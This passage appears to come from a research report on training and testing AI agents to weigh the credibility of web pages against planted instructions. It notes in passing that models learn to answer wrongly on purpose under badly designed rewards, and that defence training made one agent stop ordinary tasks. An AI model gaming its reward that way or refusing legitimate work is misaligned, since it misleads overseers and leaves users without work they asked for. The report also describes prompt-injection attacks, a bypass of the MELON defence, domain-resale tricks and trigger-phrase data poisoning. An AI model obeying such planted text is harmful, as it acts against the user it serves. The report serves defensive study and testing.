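Faster learning doesn't show that the model learned which sites are honest. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with meaningless codes and concluded that the markers helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) adds that only fine-grained markers speed up pretraining, so a label that just divided pages into old and new might teach a model very little.

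In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether models can learn which sources to believe. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a model (trained it further, after pretraining) on statements about who each alias stood for and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did.

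The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same tags but no questions. It absorbed more from statements with the reliable tag, although nobody had told it what the tags meant. The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. The researchers also couldn't explain why, in one test, the model absorbed more from statements with a tag it had never seen than from those with the reliable tag.

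In another version, the reliable tag was right most of the time instead of always. The model then absorbed false statements with that tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. In the same way, the resold Gridpull domain could mislead a model that had learned to trust the developers' site.

These early experiments concern what a model absorbs during training, which may differ from how it treats a page it reads while working for a user. Even during training, markers don't fully control what a model absorbs. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on documents with clear notices saying they were false. The models easily recognised the notices when asked about them, but the training still made them more likely to believe the documents.

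### Fine-tuning on credibility labels

Developers can also train a model to use credibility labels on the pages it retrieves. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) built about 15,000 training examples in which each document was labelled as having high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5 wrote explanations that led from the labelled documents to the known right answers, and the researchers fine-tuned small models to produce similar explanations.

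In one test, three quarters of the news articles supplied with each question were fake. A Mistral model given the labels in its prompt without fine-tuning answered 31.5% of the questions correctly, while a fine-tuned one answered 61.3%. These models are now old, but the comparison suggests that training can teach a model to use labels it would otherwise mostly ignore.

The test made this fairly easy, because every fake article had a low label. The models learned to obey labels without learning to work out which sources deserved them. An agent on the open web would need something else to produce the labels. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from how well it agrees with the other documents retrieved, and acknowledges that this can fail when most of them are unreliable. An attacker could cause this failure by planting several pages that agree with each other.

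Pan and colleagues also counted age against a document. In their test, the credibility label started from the document's relevance to the question, fell one level for each set period between publication and the question, and was capped at the source's reliability. If the period were 30 days (an invented figure), a highly relevant article from a reliable source would drop from high to low after 60 days. This is reasonable for a question about current news, but it would also give the Gridpull manual a low label for being outdated. Because a single label can't show whether a page is outdated or planted, an agent needs a separate estimate of each.

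Discarding documents with low labels gave worse results than letting a fine-tuned model weigh them, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the models that discarded documents lacked that fine-tuning.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever earns a high reward. To obtain honest probabilities, the reward can include a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the model does best on average by reporting what it really believes. The most common is the Brier score, which is a penalty. If r is the reported probability that a page is planted, and o is 1 if it is planted and 0 if it isn't, the penalty is

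(r − o)².

Suppose 2% of some class of pages are planted, the model can't tell which, and its reported probability that a page is planted is scored by squared error. If it reports 0.02, the penalty is 0.98² = 0.9604 on a planted page and 0.02² = 0.0004 on a genuine one, for an average of 0.02 × 0.9604 + 0.98 × 0.0004 = 0.0196. If it reports 0.5, the penalty is always 0.25, about thirteen times as large, so the scoring discourages exaggerated suspicion.

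More generally, if p is the true share of planted pages, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if r equals p. The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log r for a planted page and −log(1 − r) for an honest one, is also lowest on average only when r equals p.

| Reported probability, when 2% are planted | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
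|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | Unlimited |
| 0.002 | 0.0199 | 0.126 |
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.0520 | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

When attacks are rare, the Brier score is a weak training signal. At the top of the table, a model that never reports suspicion scores only 0.0004 worse than one that reports it honestly, so training does little to correct it. Averages hide the same problem in existing detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested a detector whose stated probabilities were off by an average of only 0.06 on a mixture of harmless and planted text, but by 0.91 on the planted text alone.

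The logarithmic score punishes complacency much more heavily. Developers could also train on a mixture with many more planted pages than the real web, then correct the model's odds for the difference:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real odds of planting ÷ odds of planting in training).

If half of the training pages were planted, a rating of 90% would mean odds of 9 to 1 that a page is planted. Where only 2% of pages are planted, the corrected odds are 9 × (2/98), or a probability of about 16%. At 8 planted pages per million, the same rating would mean a probability of about 72 in a million. The correction assumes that planted and honest pages each look the same in training as they do in use.

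### Calibration rewards in practice

Researchers have used such rewards mainly to make models honest about whether their own answers are right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, a model trained only to be correct had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning its stated confidence typically differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points. The new reward reduced the error to 0.03 and hardly changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0%).

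On six other sets of questions the error was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 of the model trained only to be correct. But an agent whose probabilities were off by 21 points couldn't tell a 2% risk from a 10% risk. Developers would probably have to train suspicion on web pages directly rather than hope it carries over from answering questions.

The reward for correctness is necessary because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence. If it honestly attempted a question it had a 50% chance of getting right, its expected penalty would be 0.25. With the correctness reward added, an honest attempt with probability p of success scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward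 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to answer wrongly on purpose under badly designed rewards. They also proved that the combination stops being safe if the Brier penalty counts for more than the correctness reward. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same combination.

A model rating a page it has been given can't raise its score this way, because its rating doesn't change whether the page is planted. The logarithmic score is therefore safe here, although it can encourage wrong answers when the model also chooses the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward in this safer way, to score confidence in an answer the model has already given. An agent that chose which pages to open could still raise its score by opening only pages that were easy to judge, so developers would need to set the pages in advance or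 also reward the agent for finishing the user's task.

The nearest test on planted instructions is discouraging. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) evaluated Jev, a commercial model trained with reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities for decisions, in *From Detection to Decision*. On 47,611 examples, Jev rated 64.9% of the attacks as less than 50% likely to be attacks. Its probabilities were not consistently better than those of an ordinary detector recalibrated on similar data.

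This failure may be partly due to the test mixture, which was 88% attacks. A model calibrated for settings where attacks are rare would give probabilities far too low for this test. Lan and colleagues also asked Jev only one fixed question about each text and didn't correct its probabilities for the mixture. Still, training a model to be calibrated in general evidently doesn't make it calibrated on every set of pages.

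Recalibrating an existing detector takes less work than retraining it, but achieves less. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a standard adjustment roughly halved the calibration error of two detectors but left their false alarms unchanged. The adjustment makes probabilities more or less extreme without moving them across 50%, so the detectors flagged the same text as before.

### When only attacks count

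A simpler reward would only subtract one point for each successful attack. If two of 100 pages were planted, an agent that trusted them all would lose two points. An agent that rejected all 100 would lose nothing, the same as one that correctly identified both planted pages, and rejecting everything is much easier to learn. If the agent also lost 0.05 points for each honest page it rejected, rejecting everything would lose it 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 points, which is worse than trusting everything.

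Real defence training can produce a milder version of this problem. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to resist planted instructions also stopped following legitimate guidance from their tools. In one example, a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. The original model retrieved a verification code through its tools and finished the job, but the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. Its training had often penalised it for following instructions in tool results and had rarely rewarded it for following useful ones.

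To correct this, Dhouib and colleagues had the original model invent tasks that it could complete only by acting on guidance in a tool's output. The model also wrote attacks and inserted them into copies of those outputs. They then trained a second copy of the model to respond to both the clean and attacked outputs as the original had responded to the clean ones. On AgentDojo, this cut a Gemma model's attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell by one percentage point. An earlier training method gave the same protection but lowered task completion by seven points.

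This is good evidence that training on matched clean and attacked examples can reduce successful attacks without teaching a model to refuse. But the method doesn't produce a probability, and like the condition Qu and colleagues proposed, it works only if the planted text is irrelevant to the user's task. The altered sentence on the resold Gridpull page is relevant to the user's task.

### The same text with different histories

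To learn how much weight to give a page's history, a model needs training examples that pair similar text with different histories. The proposed examples below use the Gridpull case.

| Text | Records shown to the model | Planted? | What the model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blogger's correct command | First seen a week ago | No | New text can be honest |
| The order to upload a configuration file | First seen yesterday, in a thread from 2017 | Yes | An old page can contain new text |
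| The same order | First seen three years ago | Yes | Planted text stays planted as it ages |
| The altered "official" sentence | Declared date 2014, first seen after the sale | Yes | The page's own date can be false |
| The original "official" sentence | Declared date 2014, first seen in 2014 | No | An independent record can support a date |

Developers could obtain the planted instructions from collections such as Khodayari and colleagues', and look up ordinary pages in the same archives. They would also need pages with no archived copy, since an agent will encounter many. Planted lies are harder to collect because someone has to establish that each claim is false and that its author meant to mislead. Developers could write the lies themselves, but a model might learn to recognise the developers' style instead of the deception.

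The proportion of old to new dates in the training examples matters as much as the variety of examples. If developers showed the model every text equally often with an old and a new date, it would learn to ignore age, whereas if all the planted examples were new, it would learn to treat age as nearly decisive. An even split is sensible for a signal the attacker controls, such as the declared date. For first-seen dates, the examples should match the proportions on the real web, but nobody has measured those well, and training can't supply the missing likelihood ratio for age.

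No published experiment seems to have trained an agent on page ages in this way. The closest is Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. They gave models claims to check, with evidence from sources labeled high-trust or low-trust, then swapped the labels without changing the evidence. They think the labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it searches further, but not its verdict.

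The models' confidence and searching changed in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed some verdicts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made this worse in the larger of two Qwen models, where the share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. Although the reward did not refer to trust marks, every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false, which may have taught the model a shortcut.

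Su and colleagues then trained the models on each claim twice, once with the original marks and once with them swapped, keeping the correct verdict the same. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings and preserved appropriate changes in confidence. They detected no benefit in the 8-billion-parameter model. Training was very short, so the method may need more data.

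Their rule about verdicts would be too strict for the Gridpull package. If two pages name different packages and nothing in the text favours either, the publisher's record should affect which page the agent believes. The rule makes more sense for marks that an attacker could change, or when the evidence already settles the question.

### When the source becomes a shortcut

A model can learn to favour certain sources even when it isn't directly rewarded for doing so. Song and colleagues found that shopping agents prefer certain sites, and they also tested how such a preference might arise. They trained three models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the user's request. They labelled the products with invented shop names, such as Kelto and Varnis, and varied how often the better product came from a given shop.

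When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time between two equally good products. They chose it about 50% of the time when the shop had the better product in half of the training pairs, and 25% to 29% of the time when it had the better product in only 20%. The product descriptions contained everything the models needed, so the shop's name should have made no difference.

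An agent trained to find correct web pages could learn the same kind of shortcut. Old, well-known sites are probably right more often than unknown blogs, so rewarding correct answers would also reward choosing old sites. The agent might then prefer the resold Gridpull domain to the blog post even after a package registry confirmed the blogger's command.

Balanced training can remove an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over other shops in 54% to 63% of pairs of equal products. After training on examples in which Amazon had the better product half of the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. But this removes a source's influence altogether, which goes too far if the source's record is informative. Developers would also need examples in which the text leaves the answer open and the record helps, so that the model learns when to use the record.

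### Reputations that an attacker can write

The web text in pretraining data also shapes how models assess sites, and attackers can add to that text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents it takes to implant a behaviour. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally, but the attack failed with 100.

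The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't protect them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. If reputations work similarly, an attacker might need only a few hundred pages praising a domain, rather than a fixed share of the web, to make a model rate it favorably.

There is good reason to doubt that condition. The trigger phrase had no other meaning for the model to unlearn, whereas a famous site's reputation rests on thousands of honest mentions that an attacker would have to outweigh. A new name has few or none, so the buyer of Gridpull's old domain would probably find it easier to create a good reputation for a new package than to ruin a well-known one's. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the behaviour survives the later training that turns a model into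 an assistant. In a related experiment, they found that further training on clean text gradually weakened it.

Training on false documents can influence a model without any trigger. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false facts about capital cities, and the models gave the false answers 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In a game that required the same knowledge, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. For some facts, the models still answered correctly when asked, but their choices in the game shifted towards the false answer. Asking a model whether it trusts a domain may therefore not reveal how the domain affects its decisions.

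A learned reputation can also be out of date without anyone attacking the training data. A model that finished training before the sale of Gridpull's old domain would still associate it with Gridpull's developers. Model developers could include training examples where a familiar site has a new owner and a current record contradicts what the model learned, and reward the model for following the record.

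## How calibrated suspicion could be checked

After training an agent on matched examples, a developer still has to test whether it treats a page's history sensibly on pages it has never seen. Most existing benchmarks address the simpler question of how often an agent follows planted instructions.

### What existing benchmarks measure

InjecAgent, an early benchmark from 2024, gives an agent an ordinary task and a tool output containing an instruction to do something harmful or leak private data. Syed and colleagues count 1,054 cases in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). They report that an agent running on GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time, and that attacks worked better when the attacker reinforced the instruction.

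*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 attack cases in settings such as email, banking and travel booking. The planted text appears where a stranger could have put it, such as the body of an email. A program checks whether the money moved or the email went out, so nobody has to interpret the agent's answer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the benchmark also gives the agent each attacker's task as an ordinary request. Without that check, an agent that was unable to transfer money would look secure.

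Later benchmarks use more realistic settings. WASP plants instructions where a web-browsing agent will encounter them and, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, separates agents that start on the attacker's goal from agents that complete it. *INFUSE* (2026) tests command-line agents and records the channel each instruction came through. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn, the benchmark on which CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks, includes helpful instructions from third parties. AgentDyn is therefore better suited than most benchmarks to detecting false rejection, because an agent that ignores everything it reads will do badly on it.

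The strongest current scores come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions to attack leading models. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. Safety classifiers passed 23% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, so its score reflects the product more than the model. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2.

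OpenAI uses its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions planted in outside content succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures aren't comparable because the attacks and tasks differ.

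None of these benchmarks appears to vary a page's age, its author's record or its link history, and no published study seems to have given agents verified page ages and measured the effect on attacks.

### The same instruction in different places

The closest experiment, by Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Where You Inject Matters*, varied the location of an injected instruction. They built 30 long tasks in which an agent goes through many files, pages and messages. They planted the same instruction in one place at a time and counted only the runs in which the agent read it. GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction in a project's README or to-do file 2.6 times as often as the same instruction in a code or data file. For one type of attack, the rate was 86% in the README and 30% in a data file. Other models were vulnerable in different places.

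This large effect shows that agents give some places more authority than others, even without a rule to do so. It doesn't isolate trust, though, because people write README files to tell readers what to do, so an instruction fits in better there than in a table of numbers. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping only the marks on a statement, but their marks indicated whether a source was trusted, not how old the text was.

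The experiment also helps show what a test of age has to control. GPT-4o obeyed 51.2% of instructions at the end of a text and 39.5% at the start, so the test must keep the planted passage in the same position. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened README and to-do files in under 5% of its runs, which left very few cases to measure. A test of age should therefore record how often the agent opens each page as well as what it does after reading it. Otherwise, the test would not detect an agent skipping every new page in the search results.

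A failed attack doesn't prove that the agent was suspicious. When GPT-4o read an instruction and the attack failed, it ignored the instruction 81.3% of the time and openly rejected it 0.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 openly rejected the instruction in about a third of such cases.

### A matched test of age and source

In the Gridpull case, testers could write two versions of one installation page, identical except that the clean version gives the correct command and the planted version names the attacker's package. They would test each version with four histories, in which an archive first recorded the passage either three years ago or yesterday and the site is either well known or unknown. The user's request and the search ranking would stay the same across all eight combinations. The order to upload a configuration file would need its own set of eight, since agents resist orders better than false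 claims.

For every run, the testers would record whether the attack succeeded, whether the agent rejected a clean page, whether it finished the user's task, and how likely it thought the passage was to be planted. They should ask for that probability in a copy of the conversation after the agent has acted, because the question itself could make the agent more careful. These results are invented:

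| Passage first seen | Site | Attack success, planted version | False rejection, clean version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | Well known | 9% | 1% |
| Three years ago | Unknown | 6% | 3% |
| Yesterday | Well known | 5% | 4% |
| Yesterday | Unknown | 2% | 12% |

Averaged over the two kinds of site, a new date lowers attack success from 7.5% to 3.5% and raises false rejection from 2% to 8%. If 2% of new pages are planted, then in 1,000 new pages the extra caution prevents 0.8 successful attacks and wrongly rejects about 59 more honest pages. The caution is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 73 times as much harm as rejecting an honest page.

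The crossed test measures how strongly an agent reacts to age, not how strongly it should. Half of the old pages and half of the new ones are planted, so age is no evidence at all within the test. The stated probabilities help here. Because the text is the same, Bayes' rule gives

odds with the new date ÷ odds with the old date = likelihood ratio the agent assigns to "new" rather than "old".

If the agent rates the passage 1% likely to be planted with the old date and 4% with the new one, the odds ratio is (4/96) ÷ (1/99), or about 4.1. Researchers could compare this with the odds ratio on the real web, once someone has measured it.

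Changing other records one at a time would reveal particular mistakes. A new declared date should hardly affect the agent's suspicion if the first-seen date stays the same, and neither should a missing archive record. A day-old passage on a ten-year-old page should raise about as much suspicion as a day-old passage on a new page of the same site.

The clean pages also provide a baseline for attack success, because a model sometimes does what the attacker wants by chance. In *LongPIBench* (2026), one small model's email summaries met the attacker's goal 2% of the time with no planted text and 34% to 79% of the time with it. An agent that scored 2% on that task with planted text would be resisting every attack.

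Testers should run the model both on its own and inside the whole product. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw's standard software. The software lowered attack success for two of them but made Gemini 3 Flash more susceptible to forged institutions.

### How many cases the test needs

Good agents now fail so rarely that a small test can't tell them apart. Suppose an agent falls for 2% of planted passages with a new date and 4% with an old one. The number of cases needed for each date is

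n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting one that does. For 2% and 4%, this is 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per date.

Testing every text with both dates can reduce the number of cases needed. In the best case, where every attack that works with the new date also works with the old one, about 390 pairs are enough. More detailed questions require more cases. Testers need about four times as many to detect an equally large difference between the effect of age on well-known sites and its effect on unknown ones.

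The formula assumes that cases are independent, but repeated attacks on one scenario are not. VentureBeat reported that one attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. Anthropic's coding test has 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If ρ were 0.1 (an invented figure), those 8,000 attempts would provide as much information as about 380 independent ones. Writing more scenarios is therefore a better use of money than repeating the same ones.

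A score of zero needs similar care. When Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards for browser agents, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. Zero successes in n independent cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n, or 2.7% here. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Measuring calibration

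To check the stated probabilities, testers sort passages into groups by the probability the agent gave and count how many in each group really were planted. This needs a sample in which planted pages are as rare, and as old or new, as they are in real use. The eight-way test can't provide that. Here is an invented example with 10,000 passages, 200 of them planted:

| Average stated probability | Passages | Planted | Actual share | Gap in percentage points |
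|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 54 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 800 | 56 | 7% | 3 |
| 50% | 150 | 48 | 32% | 18 |
| 90% | 50 | 42 | 84% | 6 |

A reliability diagram plots each group's stated probability along the bottom and its actual share of planted passages up the side. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. All four points here fall below it, so the agent is too suspicious in every group. The 18-point gap is far too large to be chance, but the 6-point gap could well be, since finding 42 planted passages out of 50 is compatible with a true share from about 71% to 92%.

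The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

0.90 × 0.4 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.015 × 18 + 0.005 × 6 = 0.9 percentage points.

The average error looks excellent because nine tenths of the passages are in the group where the agent had little opportunity to be wrong. The average almost hides the error in the 50% group, where the agent has to decide whether to check a page. An agent that rated every passage at 0% would have an average error of only 2 points. If 8 pages per million were planted, that agent's error would be 0.0008 points, even though it would never suspect a page.

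Testers should therefore publish the whole table and score planted passages separately. The agent in the table gave those passages an average probability of 34%. Testers should also report AUC, the measure used in the spam studies, which is the chance that a planted passage gets a higher rating than an honest one. This agent scores 0.84. An agent that rated every passage at exactly 2% would be perfectly calibrated but score only 0.5.

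The main difficulty in testing for rare attacks is collecting a large enough sample. If 8 pages per million are planted, testers would have to gather 125,000 random pages to expect one planted page. They can add known planted pages and give them less weight in the results, but they still need many clean pages to measure the false alarm rate. One false alarm in 5,000 clean pages is a rate of 200 per million, 25 times the share of planted pages. A test with 5,000 clean pages therefore can't show whether most of an agent's alarms would be right.

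### An attacker who knows the rule

A fixed set of attacks makes almost any defence look better than it is, because the people who wrote the attacks hadn't seen the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Programs proposed attacks, scored the model's responses, and repeatedly altered the best attempts. The resulting attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist planted instructions rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with the adapted ones.

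Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, which is standard in computer security. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool's output. If the agent takes the same action both times, the output must have caused it. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without using knowledge of this design. An attacker who knew about it added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

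The same thing happened to newer models when Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. In Anthropic's coding test, without extra safeguards, the success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, since the attacker had been trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Every successful attack counted against Fable 5.1 occurred when an older model answered in its place, and none occurred in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

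In 2025, people were still the best attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition whose more than 500 participants collectively broke every scenario in one comparison, while the search program broke 69%. Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI found that its program, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

These attackers could change only their words. To test a rule about age or links, testers would also have to give the attacker the exact rule and a limited amount of money and time. The attacker could buy an expired domain, pay for links, post on an old forum or wait. The simulated records would have to change as real ones do, so buying a domain would give the attacker its old links but leave earlier archive copies unchanged.

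The result would be an attack success rate for each attacker budget. Suppose a rule that distrusts new domains cuts the rate from 20% to 5% when the attacker spends nothing, but only to 19% when the attacker spends $60. A rule that compares passages with archived copies might hold the rate at 6% until the attacker waits a year. A test that gave the attacker no budget would rank the first rule slightly higher, even though an attacker could defeat it for $60.

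How much the attacker learns from each failure also matters. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares an attacker who uses a fixed page with one who can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and read its explanations. It also tests pages refined against a different agent. If an agent explains that it rejected a page because the domain was too new, the attacker learns to buy an older one. Testers should run age rules with and without such explanations.

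### Replaying the web

Live pages change between runs, so testers need to save the search results and pages and serve every agent the same copies. Chen and colleagues did this for SearchGEO with cached Google results, but let the agent search the live web when it strayed from the expected topic. Paywalls and blocks on automated reading left about 30% of the honest results with only a snippet. The planted pages had full text, which may have made them more persuasive than the honest ones.

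A replay for testing age would have to include the archive, the domain registry and the package registry as they stood on the day the pages were saved. An agent that could reach the real archive could identify the invented pages because the archive would have no record of them. A model's training data can also reveal the answer. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so for a replay from March 2026 it might already include reports that a domain had been sold or an attack exposed. The saved pages should therefore be newer than the training data of every model in the test.

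Dates can reveal a test in simpler ways. If every planted page carries the date of the test, as in SAFESEARCH, an agent could learn to pass by checking the date. A passage supposedly archived in 2014 would also reveal the test if it mentioned a package named this autumn. Testers can check whether dates and sources give clues by training a simple classifier on them alone. In the eight-way test, the classifier should do no better than chance at telling planted pages from clean ones. If it does better, an agent could be using the same clues to get its score.

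The results will also go out of date, since attackers will adapt to the signals agents use. Gray Swan updates its benchmark with attacks from new competitions. Anthropic excludes models targeted in those competitions from its comparison, because competitors tailor their attacks to the models they are targeting. For age and provenance, testers could keep one set of saved pages permanently and collect a fresh sample every few months. If an agent's score changes on the saved set, the agent has changed. If the score falls only on the fresh sample, the web has probably changed, perhaps because attackers have started buying older domains. Developers would then need to measure the likelihood ratio for age again.
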